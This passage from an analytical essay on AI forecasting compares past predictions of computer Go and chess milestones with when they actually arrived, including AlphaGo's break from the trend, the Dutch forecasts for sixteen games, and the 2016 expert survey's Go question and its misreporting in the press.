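Go players on the forum where yoyoma posted made shorter-term forecasts from the same record. In a June 2011 poll in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 19 of 30 voters expected a program to hold 6 dan in less than a year. It took nine and a half months. When yoyoma asked about 7 dan in March 2012, 22 of 27 voters expected it within two years, and one member wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown. It took three years and ten months, and nobody had chosen the three-to-five-year option.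 The median voter expected 7 dan between March 2013 and March 2014, so it came two to three years later than forecast.

One participant in the 2011 discussion, who posted as palapiku, called progress "stunning" and also guessed that better-than-human play might be ten years away. His error is about −5 years. Yamashita extrapolated from much the same progress that year and forecast four years. This is perhaps the fairest comparison between guessing and extrapolating the trend, although it is only one pair of forecasts.

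Extending the trend worked better for Go than guessing. Yamashita was off by a year or two, while the two people who guessed ten years in 2011 and 2014 were off by five and eight. Hsu's 2007 forecast of ten years was close, but he had also calculated it, from computing speed. Bostrom's forecast is the exception, and it suggests that a correct rate is of little use without a careful estimate of the gap. The sample is also tiny and was chosen with hindsight. Brundage mentioned Yamashita's forecast after Fan Hui's defeat had made a forecast of 2015 worth mentioning, and anyone who extends the trend today knows which gaps and rates give a good answer.

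### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

On the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took this as evidence that a new algorithm can produce a sudden jump in ability. He attributed the decade figure to DeepMind's paper, but Silver and colleagues were describing opinion there, not the trend. A fairly simple trend line was right in this case, even though opinion was wrong.

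The games AlphaGo played against other programs are better evidence of a break in the trend. AlphaGo gave each program four stones and still won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone, 86 per cent against Zen and 99 per cent against Pachi, as yoyoma pointed out the same day. The record, which had not moved for more than three years, had therefore jumped by more than four stones.

At one stone a year, this jump represents four or five years of progress. It represents a decade only if programs would otherwise have gained less than half a stone a year, as they had since 2012 but not in the decades before. The long-run trend, extended from March 2012, reaches the level of a 9-dan professional in September 2015, a month before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. AlphaGo therefore broke sharply with the three flat years before it, but was almost exactly as strong as the earlier trend implied a program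 would be by then.

In *CGOS max rating graph*, Yamashita (2020) plotted the highest rating on another server, where programs play only each other. He found slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump on the full board in 2016. But the server was out of action from 2012 to 2015, the years that matter most, so a gradual rise in that period would look like a jump on his graph. He saw no comparable jump on the small board, where improvement was hard even for the newer programs.

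Brundage argued that the jump was smaller than it looked, partly because other programs had started to improve again before the announcement. Researchers at Facebook had combined a neural network with tree search in a program called darkfmcts3. It held a solid 5 dan rank on KGS, two or three dan higher than a few months earlier, though only one or two people were working on it. An experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, reached 7 dan while running on two ordinary server processors.

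One forum member initially doubted Zen's 7-dan rank, because most of its games had been handicap games against low-dan players and only one had been an even game against a 7-dan. Within three days Zen had beaten two players ranked 7 dan and two ranked 8 dan. One of them was a European professional, though Zen moved first in that game without giving the usual compensation points. Whether or not it deserved the rank, Zen was clearly improving, and without any help from DeepMind's paper, which had only just come out. Bostrom likewise called AlphaGo's technology "very much continuous" with the work of the previous several years, in remarks reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016).

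Even so, a rank of 7 dan in fast games on a server is well short of the strength needed to beat Lee Sedol. In February 2016 the new Zen beat the 8-dan professional Atsushi Ida with a four-stone handicap, but Zen had needed the same handicap against Takemiya. One forum member thought four stones had become too large a handicap for Zen by then. The neural-network programs of 2015 show that the flat period was ending, but not that any of them would have reached the top by March 2016.

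### How much of the jump came from hardware

Brundage's main argument was about computing power. Crazy Stone ran on somewhat fewer than 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and used no graphics processors (GPUs), which are much faster at running neural networks. DeepMind tested the same AlphaGo algorithm on hardware ranging from 48 CPUs and one GPU to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The extra hardware raised its Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Brundage noted that AlphaGo on the smallest setup would have been only slightly ahead of Crazy Stone and Zen.

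The individual results from DeepMind's tests make it possible to divide up the gain:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo (match with Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo (largest version) | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The largest AlphaGo was about 1,240 points ahead of Crazy Stone. If the one-GPU version is the fair comparison, the new algorithm accounts for about 250 of those points and hardware for the other 990, or 80 per cent. If the fair comparison is the eight-GPU version, which still fits in one machine, hardware accounts for only about 280 points, or 22 per cent.

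The answers differ so much because the second GPU alone added 557 points. AlphaGo used its neural networks throughout the search, and a single GPU was probably too slow, so the program spent much of its time waiting. The one-GPU version is therefore a rather unfair test of the algorithm. Extra hardware helped much less beyond eight GPUs. DeepMind multiplied the number by 35 and gained 278 points, or roughly 50 per doubling.

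Older programs could not have closed the gap with hardware either. Grace had found that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points, and less with each further doubling. Even at 100 points per doubling, giving Crazy Stone 60 times as many CPUs, or about six doublings, would have raised it to roughly 2,530, still 360 points below AlphaGo on a single machine. Silver and colleagues also reported that AlphaGo's networks, without looking ahead at all, played about as well as the best tree-search programs. Brundage was right that hardware explains part of the jump, and it probably made the difference between a strong professional and a weaker one. But most of the advance over Crazy Stone required the new algorithm, which needed at least a few GPUs to run.

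Zen's later progress supports this. During 2016 its developers added a value network like AlphaGo's, and Zen rose to 8 dan on KGS, as forum members discussed in *Zen19K 8d*. It beat one 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap in March and another with two stones in July. Later that year it won one of three games without a handicap against Cho Chikun, running on a machine with 44 processor cores and four GPUs. In little more than a year, and without a giant cluster, Zen had closed a gap that had not changed since 2012. However, its developers had DeepMind's published method to work from and a corporate sponsor.

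### A trend for small teams

Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups were developing Go programs in 2013. Zen, Crazy Stone and Aya were each the work of one or two people. Such developers had improved Go programs by one stone a year, using computers they could afford or borrow. By Brundage's count, DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including specialists in computer Go, and gave them far more hardware than any earlier Go program was known to have used. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the month after Grace last revised her report.

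Forecasters could not have foreseen this from the strength record. The forecasts from 2011 and 2012 were accurate partly because two mistakes cancelled out. Forecasters assumed that small teams would keep gaining a stone a year, but those teams stalled. They also didn't expect anyone to spend much more on the problem, as DeepMind did. Had DeepMind worked on something else, programs might well have reached the top a few years after 2016, and Yamashita's forecast would have been another overoptimistic one about AI. A forecaster who adjusted for the slowdown in 2014 would have corrected only the first mistake and predicted a less accurate date.

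Judging by the programs' published results, Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, but he wasn't sure it was ahead of a trend that took effort, data and hardware into account. Nobody had modelled such a trend, so the question has no clear answer. He recommended separate forecasts for different levels of investment. In 2014, for example, a forecaster might have predicted 2020 if only small teams kept working on Go and 2017 if a large company took it up, and then estimated how likely a company was to do so. The record of handicap games could have helped with the 2020 date, but the forecaster would have needed to know Google's plans to estimate the chance of a large company taking up Go.

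## Forecasts for chess and other board games

Go is a single milestone, and people remember its forecasts mainly because one missed by eight years. Chess has a longer record, with four decades of predictions about when a computer would become world champion, some too early and others too late. Games researchers have also twice forecast the strength of programs in more than a dozen games at once, which makes it much harder to single out the striking misses afterwards.

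### Four decades of dates for chess

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. We use that date to judge any forecast of when a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match.

The best-known early forecast came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell the following year, he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. That deadline passed almost thirty years before Deep Blue's win. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that Simon's forecast, read in context, was as optimistic as its reputation.

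David Levy, an International Master (one rank below grandmaster), took the opposite view and bet $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. According to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*, he won the deciding match against the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½, but lost one game, the first a computer had won against a master. A machine beat a much stronger player than Levy ten years later, so the people who bet against him were probably too optimistic by a decade or less.

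Levy was even more sceptical about the world title. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him as saying in about 1973 that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he had changed his mind about an electronic world champion. His International Master forecast was technically correct, because the international chess federation didn't award titles to programs, but by 1988 a machine was playing well above that level.

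In 2012, Ken Thompson recalled being the only pessimist in a poll on when a machine would become chess champion. The poll took place at a world computer chess championship around 1980, and his answer was 2011. He knew the subject well. Belle, the program he wrote with Joe Condon, won the 1980 championship, according to Game AI Forum's *3rd World Computer Chess Championship*. But if he meant 2011 as his best guess, he was 14 years too pessimistic. The optimists would have been as far off only if they expected a machine champion within about three years.

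The best poll took place in 1989 at the championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Monty Newborn published the results in a book, and Phelps and Whitley's newsgroup thread *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993) summarises them. The mean prediction was 2005, not counting anyone who answered "never", and the median was about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the future chief engineer of Deep Blue, predicted 1994.

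| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Signed error | Forecast wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | within ten years | +30 years from the deadline | 10 years | 40 years |
| Thompson | about 1980 | 2011 | −14 years | 31 years | 17 years |
| Levy, extending a trend | 1986 | 1994 | +3 years | 8 years | 11 years |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | about 2000 | −3 years | 11 years | 8 years |
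| Levy, in the same poll | 1989 | 2014 | −17 years | 25 years | 8 years |
| Jim Adams | early 1990 | within four years | +3 years from the deadline | 4 years | 7 years |
| Newsgroup, median of eight | March 1993 | about 2005 | −8 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| Robert Hyatt | March 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | −13 to −23 years | 17 to 27 years | 4 years |

Adams, of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave his forecast in Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990). The newsgroup median is rough because it includes one answer of "never" and one bet, and some of the eight people may have been thinking of a single game.

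Levy forecast the date twice, using different methods. In 1986 he extrapolated from the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and got 1994. In 1989 he gave his own opinion, which put the date twenty years later than his first forecast. The extrapolation was much closer to the actual date, as Yamashita's was in Go.

### Why late forecasts were too cautious

Early chess forecasts were decades too optimistic, while the forecasts after 1986 that missed by a lot were all too pessimistic. Experts may have overcorrected for the early failures, but the pattern is partly arithmetic, because people only forecast future dates. A forecast made in 1957 could be up to forty years too early, while one made in March 1993 could be at most about four years too early but any number of years too late. Even random guesses would have shifted from too early towards too late as the event approached.

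By the same arithmetic, optimistic errors shrink even if forecasters don't improve. Dividing the forecast wait by the actual wait corrects for this. Simon's forecast wait was a quarter of the actual wait, and the wait implied by Levy's line was about three-quarters of it. The Edmonton median was 1.4 times the actual wait, and the newsgroup's median was three times. By this measure, the best forecasts came from the late 1980s, and those made just before the event were worse. The people in Edmonton were better informed than the average newsgroup reader, which probably explains some of the difference.

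Robert Hyatt, who wrote the leading program Cray Blitz, knew programs' faults better than almost anyone, and this made his forecast worse. He had answered 2000 in Edmonton but moved to 2010–2020 four years later, because he had spent the time studying what programs got wrong. His example was the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn may win the game or be lost. A strong human can usually tell which, but a program couldn't search far enough ahead to see how the pieces would regroup around it. In a recent tournament game, Hyatt's own program had created such a pawn, become tied up defending it, and been lucky to draw. Hyatt thought programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge.

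Kasparov made a similar mistake about a nearer milestone, which came at least eleven years earlier than he thought possible. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recounted in *Scientific American* that a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." By the end of the year their machine Deep Thought had beaten Bent Larsen, a former candidate for the world title. The newspaper column *'Deep Thought' in chess* called this the first defeat of a leading grandmaster by a machine under tournament conditions.

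Garry Kasparov was still far stronger than any machine, and in October 1989 he beat Deep Thought in both games of a short match. Such easy wins would show a champion little of how much the machines had improved. The Los Angeles Times' *Beating the Computer at CHESS* (1989) pointed out that only the hundred or so best players in the world could still expect to beat the top machines, whereas ten years earlier any expert could.

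Several people in the 1993 thread distinguished between beating the champion in a single game and in a match. Two of them guessed that a program would first win a game in 1996, and Deep Blue did beat Kasparov in a game that February. One of the two did not expect a match win until 2020. The other said it would never happen, because no champion would agree to play once the machines were obviously getting stronger. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov fifteen months after its first game win.

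Another contributor, Steven Edwards, bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach a United States rating of 2400 before the end of 1990. Hitech did so about a year before the deadline. Edwards then bet his winnings that a program would reach world-champion level by the end of 1995. If Deep Blue's match is the test, that forecast was about a year and a half too early. A well-informed forecaster should expect modest errors like these in both directions.

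### Why chess was easier to forecast than Go

By the late 1980s, a forecaster could use a few known quantities to calculate when chess programs would match the best human player. Most of these quantities appear in the 1993 thread. Hyatt estimated that Kasparov was rated no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. Richard Title, another contributor, cited studies showing that a program gains about 200 points by searching one ply (a single move by one player) deeper. Programs therefore needed to search about one to one and a half plies deeper to match Kasparov.

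Good pruning reduces the number of positions to search to roughly its square root, so with 40 possible moves each extra ply makes the search about six times as large. Searching one ply deeper therefore requires a machine about six times as fast, and searching one and a half plies deeper requires one about sixteen times as fast, which is between 2.7 and 4 doublings of speed. If speed doubled every two years, programs would reach Kasparov's level between 1998 and 2001. Deep Blue arrived a little earlier, partly because IBM built special chips instead of waiting for ordinary ones to improve.

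The calculation assumes that an extra ply is still worth 200 points at the highest level of play. Nobody could be sure of that, and Hyatt's point about pawns was a reason to doubt it. Even so, his own estimate of the gap implied a date at least nine years earlier than the one he gave.

Simon could not have made this calculation in 1957, because there were no program ratings to extrapolate and no measurements of how much deeper search improved play. Chess forecasts improved because a record of steady progress became available, not simply because the event was nearer.

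Forecasters could not make such a calculation for Go, because progress depended on someone finding a new way to judge positions, and nobody could predict from hardware trends when that would happen. According to an article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), no program was likely to imitate the positional reading of strong players in the foreseeable future. Monte Carlo search later made progress steadier, but it had done so for only a few years when Yamashita made his forecast.

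### Sixteen games forecast in 1990

The most systematic record comes from researchers in the Netherlands. In 1990 Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg forecast how strong programs would be in 2000 at each of the games in the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for programs. They published their forecasts in 1991 under the title "Which Games Will Survive?". The computer scientist Tsan-sheng Hsu (2018), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, reproduced their table, which sorts the games into five levels:

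- **Solved:** someone has worked out the result of perfect play.
- **Above champion:** programs are definitely better than the best human.
- **World champion:** programs are equal to the best human.
- **Grandmaster:** programs beat most human players.
- **Amateur:** Hsu gives no definition.

Several later works can be used to score the forecasts. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the same games four years later. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compared the best programs with human champions just after the deadline. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, listed the games that researchers have solved since.

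| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic (three-dimensional noughts and crosses) | solved | Patashnik had solved it in 1980 | known already |
| Connect-four | solved | Allen and Allis had solved it in 1988 | known already |
| Go-moku (five in a row) | solved | Allis solved it in 1992 | on time |
| Nine men's morris | solved | Gasser solved it in the mid-1990s | on time |
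| Awari (an African sowing game) | solved | Romein and Bal solved it in 2002 | 2 years late |
| Checkers | above champion | Chinook held the world title from 1994 | on time |
| Othello | above champion | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 | on time |
| Scrabble | above champion | better than the best humans by 2001 | on time |
| Backgammon | above champion | only level with the champion in 2001 | late |
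| Renju (go-moku with restrictions on the first player) | above champion | Wágner and Virág solved it in 2000 | early |
| Chess | world champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | on time |
| Draughts on the 10 by 10 board | world champion | no clear evidence for 2000 | not scored |
| Chinese chess | grandmaster | professional 7-dan level in 2007 | about 7 years late |
| Bridge | grandmaster | not reached by 2000 | late |
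| Go, 9 by 9 board | grandmaster | Fuego beat a top professional in 2009 | about 9 years late |
| Go, 19 by 19 board | amateur | amateur | on time |

Some of these verdicts need qualification. Roijakkers (2005) dates Chinook's success to 1994, but Chinook took the checkers title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws. The column for bridge is inferred from the table's layout. In new forecasts made in 2000, researchers again predicted that bridge programs would reach grandmaster level in ten years, so they evidently thought the programs hadn't reached it yet. "Beating most human players" is also a much lower standard than "grandmaster" suggests, and taken literally, programs for Chinese chess and small-board Go may have met it sooner.

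Leaving out draughts and the two games that were already solved, one milestone came early, seven were on time and five were late. This is a good result. If the researchers meant each level as their best guess, a fair number of programs should have fallen short, and five of thirteen did. The errors lean slightly towards optimism, but the format hides some early arrivals, because Chinook's 1994 title counts as "on time" for a forecast about 2000, and no program can exceed a forecast that a game will be solved.

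The researchers also had an advantage over most forecasters because they were working on the problems themselves. Allis forecast that someone would solve go-moku, then solved it himself two years later.

Their one underestimate was for renju. In 1994 Allis still ranked renju programs below grandmaster strength, but six years later Wágner and Virág had solved the game. Renju has about 10<sup>105</sup> possible positions, far more than the 10<sup>46</sup> or so in chess. But a player who makes a threat in renju forces the opponent to reply at once, so a program can search only chains of threats and ignore nearly everything else. Wágner and Virág followed such chains up to 17 plies deep. As with AlphaGo, a better way of choosing which moves to examine brought success much sooner than expected from the usual measures of difficulty.

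### The second round, for 2010

In their 2002 paper "Games Solved: Now and in the Future", Van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck reviewed the forecasts. The second set of forecasts in Hsu's slides was made in 2000 for 2010. The table below covers the games with the clearest outcomes. It omits Scrabble, where programs were already ahead, and draughts, backgammon, bridge, Chinese chess, Hex, Amazons and Lines of Action, where the level in 2010 is harder to establish.

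| Game | Forecast for 2010 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awari | solved | solved in 2002 | on time |
| Checkers | solved | Schaeffer and colleagues solved it in 2007 | on time |
| Othello | solved | Takizawa announced a solution in 2023 | 13 years late |
| Chess | above champion | Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006 | on time |
| Go, 9 by 9 board | world champion | Fuego beat a top professional in 2009 | on time, on thin evidence |
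| Shogi (Japanese chess) | grandmaster | beat a woman professional in 2010 and a 68-year-old former champion in 2011–12 | borderline |
| Go, 19 by 19 board | amateur | Zen reached 3 dan in 2010 | on time |

Awari shows how predictable a milestone is when it depends only on computing power. Solving the game means storing the value of every position, working backwards from the final ones. In 1994 Allis put the practical limit of such methods at about 10<sup>11</sup> positions. Awari has 889 billion, nearly nine times as many, so computing capacity had to double a little over three times. At two years per doubling, it would have been enough in 2000 or 2001. Romein and Bal solved the game in 2002, using 144 processors.

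Checkers has about 10<sup>21</sup> positions, ten billion times too many for this method. According to Scheuring's *Solved Games (I)* (2010), the 2002 paper predicted that the limit would rise only to about 10<sup>13</sup>, but that someone would still solve checkers by 2010. Schaeffer's team did so by working from both ends. They stored the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. This works because captures keep removing pieces, so a game always moves towards the stored positions.

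In Othello every move adds a piece, so there is no small set of endings to store. Takizawa instead chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares that would together prove the game a draw, searched from those to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and solved these on three supercomputers. The researchers of 2000 made the same forecast for Othello and checkers, although Othello was much harder to solve. Their forecast was right for checkers but 13 years too early for Othello.

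The forecast for full-board Go was correct in both rounds but almost uninformative, because the "amateur" category is so wide that the best program rose eight ranks within it between the end of 1997 and 2010. In an editorial of about 2004, van den Herik expected slow, step-by-step progress in chess, Chinese chess and shogi until at least 2010, "and for Go even longer". He was also correct, but he gave no date for Go.

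Of the twenty forecasts from the two rounds that have a result, one game came earlier than forecast, twelve came on time, six came late, and the result for shogi depends on the definition used. These researchers had to give a forecast for every game, whether or not they had a strong opinion about it, and they were slightly too optimistic, whereas the quotations about Go suggest that researchers underestimated progress.

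### Single games and general AI

Most reviews of past AI forecasts cover predictions of general human-level intelligence, and they are much less favorable to the forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for such a machine. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates closely resembled those from non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that the machine would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast.

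This verdict doesn't apply to single games. Programs have played in tournaments every year and received ratings, so a chess forecaster could see how fast they were improving and how far they had to go. Forecasters of general AI have no comparable score. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish forecasts that extend a measured trend from those that rest on the forecaster's authority, and they accept that extending a trend can work even when nobody understands its cause. Levy's 1986 forecast for chess and Yamashita's for Go support this.

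Without such a measure, I. J. Good postponed his forecast date for advanced AI by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off explosive growth in science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

The two kinds of forecast were not always separate, however. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. When Simon predicted a computer chess champion, he said in the same talk that he expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people do. His chess forecast probably drew on a general optimism about AI, which Muehlhauser thinks peaked between 1956 and 1973. By the time of the Edmonton poll, chess was a specialised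 engineering problem with its own hardware and measurements, and the median expert forecast was off by about three years.

Not all early forecasts of AI were as optimistic as the famous quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he denied having said this. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent expected machines to take more than fifty years to reach adult human intelligence.

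## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its Go question

The 1972 survey asked computer scientists about a machine with adult human intelligence, but nobody had a scale for measuring progress towards one. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow milestones as well, including folding laundry and winning at Go after a limited number of practice games. As far as Grace knew, nobody had forecast most of these before.

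The survey avoids the main weakness of the quotations about Go, which is that people could pick out the striking misses later. Its organisers chose the tasks and recorded the answers before anyone knew how most of the forecasts would turn out, and they published the results for all 32 tasks. But the forecast dates depend heavily on how the organisers worded the questions and combined the answers. The Go question is the clearest example of this, and journalists also misreported it.

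### Who answered

Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning. They contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 of them (21 per cent) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. People with strong views about AI might be more willing to answer such a survey, so the invitation didn't mention the subject. It offered a payment, and the questionnaire was short.

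Respondents were somewhat less senior than non-respondents. They had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a random sample of 399 non-respondents, and their papers had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. They also found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They did not report the same check for the narrow milestones.

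Where respondents had studied made a larger difference. Those with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. The gap was less consistent on near-term questions. The two groups almost agreed on when machines could replace truck drivers (10.2 and 10.6 years) but were ten years apart on shop assistants.

Each of the 352 respondents forecast only four of the 32 milestones, which the survey software picked at random. Milestones received 44 forecasts on average, ranging from 24 for beating the best players at the video game StarCraft II to 52 for working out the physical laws of a virtual world. The organisers also split the respondents between two versions of the question, so some medians come from only about a dozen people.

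The respondents also had little time to think. The questionnaire, available as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, gave an estimated time of 12 minutes and asked for "current best guesses". The milestones were the fifth of seven parts and required twelve numbers from each person. If every part took equally long, respondents spent under nine seconds on each number. Their answers are quick impressions from people who knew the field well. Levy's chess line and Yamashita's Go forecast took more work, and we can't tell from the survey what the same researchers would have said after an afternoon with the data.

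### From three numbers to a date

Half of the respondents got fixed-probability questions. They wrote down how many years it would take until a task had a 10 per cent chance of being feasible, then a 50 per cent chance and a 90 per cent chance. The others got fixed-years questions, and wrote down the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper gives the middle period as 25 years, but the published question has 20.)

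Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve that shows the chance of success rising with time. Grace and colleagues drew the whole curve using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100 per cent. Two numbers determine the curve's shape and how far it stretches in time. That is usually too few to match three points exactly, so they chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps from the points. They then averaged the curves from both versions of the question and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

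The paper calls the resulting year the "median", although it is not the middle answer of any group of people. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace and her co-author John Salvatier worked, published the ordinary medians in a longer account of the results, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It lists each milestone's median separately for the two versions. One milestone can therefore have three different forecasts from the same survey, all correctly reported.

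For the Go milestone, the median answers were 3.5, 8.5 and 19.5 years in the fixed-probability version and 10, 25 and 60 per cent in the fixed-years version. Fitting a gamma curve to each set of answers, as if one person had given it, yields roughly the following chances of success.

| Years after the survey | Fixed-probability person | Fixed-years person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 4% | 14% |
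| 10 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| 15 | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| 20 | 93% | 24% | 59% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 60% | 80% |

The first person's curve reaches 50 per cent after 8.5 years and the second person's after about 40. Their average reaches it after about 15, a date that neither of them would give. The paper's figure of 17.6 years comes from the curves of all 42 people who forecast this milestone. It is a compromise between two groups that disagreed widely, and hardly anyone in either group may have thought it was right.

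The paper's chart of the milestones also shows a bar around each date, running from the year when the average curve reaches 25 per cent to the year when it reaches 75 per cent. The bar shows how uncertain the respondents were about the future, not how much the date might have changed with a different 42 people.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two versions of the question are logically equivalent. Someone who thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible in ten years should answer "ten years" when asked for the time and "50 per cent" when asked for the probability. But the group asked for probabilities usually gave later forecasts.

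The clearest case is a song good enough for the US top 40. People who gave a number of years put an even chance at ten years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 27.5 per cent. The table below lists some other milestones, with the paper's combined figure in the last column.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance (fixed-probability) | Chance within 10 years (fixed-years) | Combined estimate in the paper |
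|---|---|---|---|
| Song for the US top 40 | 10 | 27.5% | 11.4 years |
| Song that passes for a chosen artist's | 10 | 60% | 10.8 years |
| Transcribing speech in a noisy place | 10 | 65% | 7.8 years |
| History essay for high school | 7 | 25% | 9.6 years |
| Telephone banking | 6 | 40% | 8.2 years |
| Answering easily searched factual questions | 5 | 50% | 7.2 years |
| Go with limited training | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 years |

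Fifteen of the 32 milestones allow a direct comparison, because the fixed-probability group said they would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving within exactly ten years. If the wording made no difference, the other group should have given each about a 50 per cent chance over the same period. It gave seven of them less than 50 per cent, five exactly 50, and three more than 50, with an average of 42 per cent. The three above 50 per cent were imitating a chosen artist, transcription, and assembling any Lego set from its instructions.

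The difference is larger for milestones that people thought were near. For six of them, including telephone banking and folding laundry, the fixed-probability group put the 90 per cent point at exactly ten years. The fixed-years group gave the same milestones chances of between 40 and 70 per cent by then.

Because the groups were small, some of the individual gaps are probably accidents of who got which version, but the overall pattern can't be dismissed that way. The organisers had seen the same pattern in earlier tests on paid online volunteers, and it also appears in their question about HLMI. People who named years gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 40 years, while people who named probabilities gave it 30 per cent over the same period.

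Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. They didn't explain why the answers differed. One plausible cause is that a fixed-probability question makes people assume success, because they have to name a year by which the task is 90 per cent likely to be done, even if they think there is a fair chance that nobody will ever manage it. Another is that the numbers in a question influence the answers. A list that runs to 50 years makes ten years look short, much as the 2012 show of hands at the Turing celebration may have made long forecasts for Go look normal by starting at ninety.

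Respondents who had to name a year also favored ten years, which was the median forecast for nearly half of the milestones, including tasks as different as running a race on two legs and explaining a computer's moves in a game. Coulom also said ten years when he was asked about Go in 2014. Some of these forecasts may mean little more than that the forecaster expected the milestone within their career, but not soon.

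The survey's best-known result about narrow milestones is that researchers expected 20 of the 32 within ten years, but that count combines estimates from both versions of the question. The fixed-probability medians alone put 28 of the 32 within ten years, while the fixed-years medians give only 16 a chance of 50 per cent or more in that time. The ten years ended in mid-2026. If half of the 32 had become feasible by then, the respondents who named probabilities would look well calibrated and those who named years would look far too optimistic, though both groups came from the same two conferences.

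### What the Go question asked

The survey opened seven weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended. The press had covered the match widely, and Fortune (2016) called it "a momentous milestone" the following week. Grace and colleagues didn't ask machine-learning researchers when a computer would beat the best Go players, which would have been a pointless question by then.

The survey's version of the question limited the program to as many training games as a top human player has had. This was still hard because AlphaGo had needed far more practice than that. According to estimates in a note under the question, Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million against itself, which is about 2,000 times as many. Even 50,000 is generous for a human, since it works out at five or six games a day for 25 years.

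The milestone uses Go to test how efficiently a program learns. A program can get better at Go by using more computers to play more games, which is how AlphaGo became so strong, but to meet the survey's condition it has to learn much more from each game. The trends in the earlier forecasts, handicap stones and server ranks, measured only how well programs played. A forecaster in 2016 had no similar record of how many games programs needed to reach a given strength.

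The two versions of the Go question gave very different answers. Respondents who named years gave a median of 8.5 years for a 50 per cent chance, or the end of 2024. Respondents who named probabilities put the chance of reaching the milestone at 10 per cent by mid-2026, 25 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2066. The combined estimate was 17.6 years, or early 2034. Only about twenty people answered each version, so a few very optimistic or pessimistic answers could have shifted either median substantially.

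### How a forecast for 2034 became one for 2027

When the paper came out in 2017, some reports left out the condition about training. InsideHook wrote that the researchers had made their predictions in 2015 and expected AI to beat a human at Go by 2027, although this had already happened. A reader would conclude that AlphaGo had arrived eleven years earlier than hundreds of experts predicted, a worse miss than Coulom's.

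Inverse printed the milestone's full wording, including the condition. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, a list of the press coverage, credits ZDNet with explaining that the question assumed equal numbers of practice games. But the same list includes a blog, Human Cusp, which said that AI had surpassed humans at Go much faster than researchers predicted.

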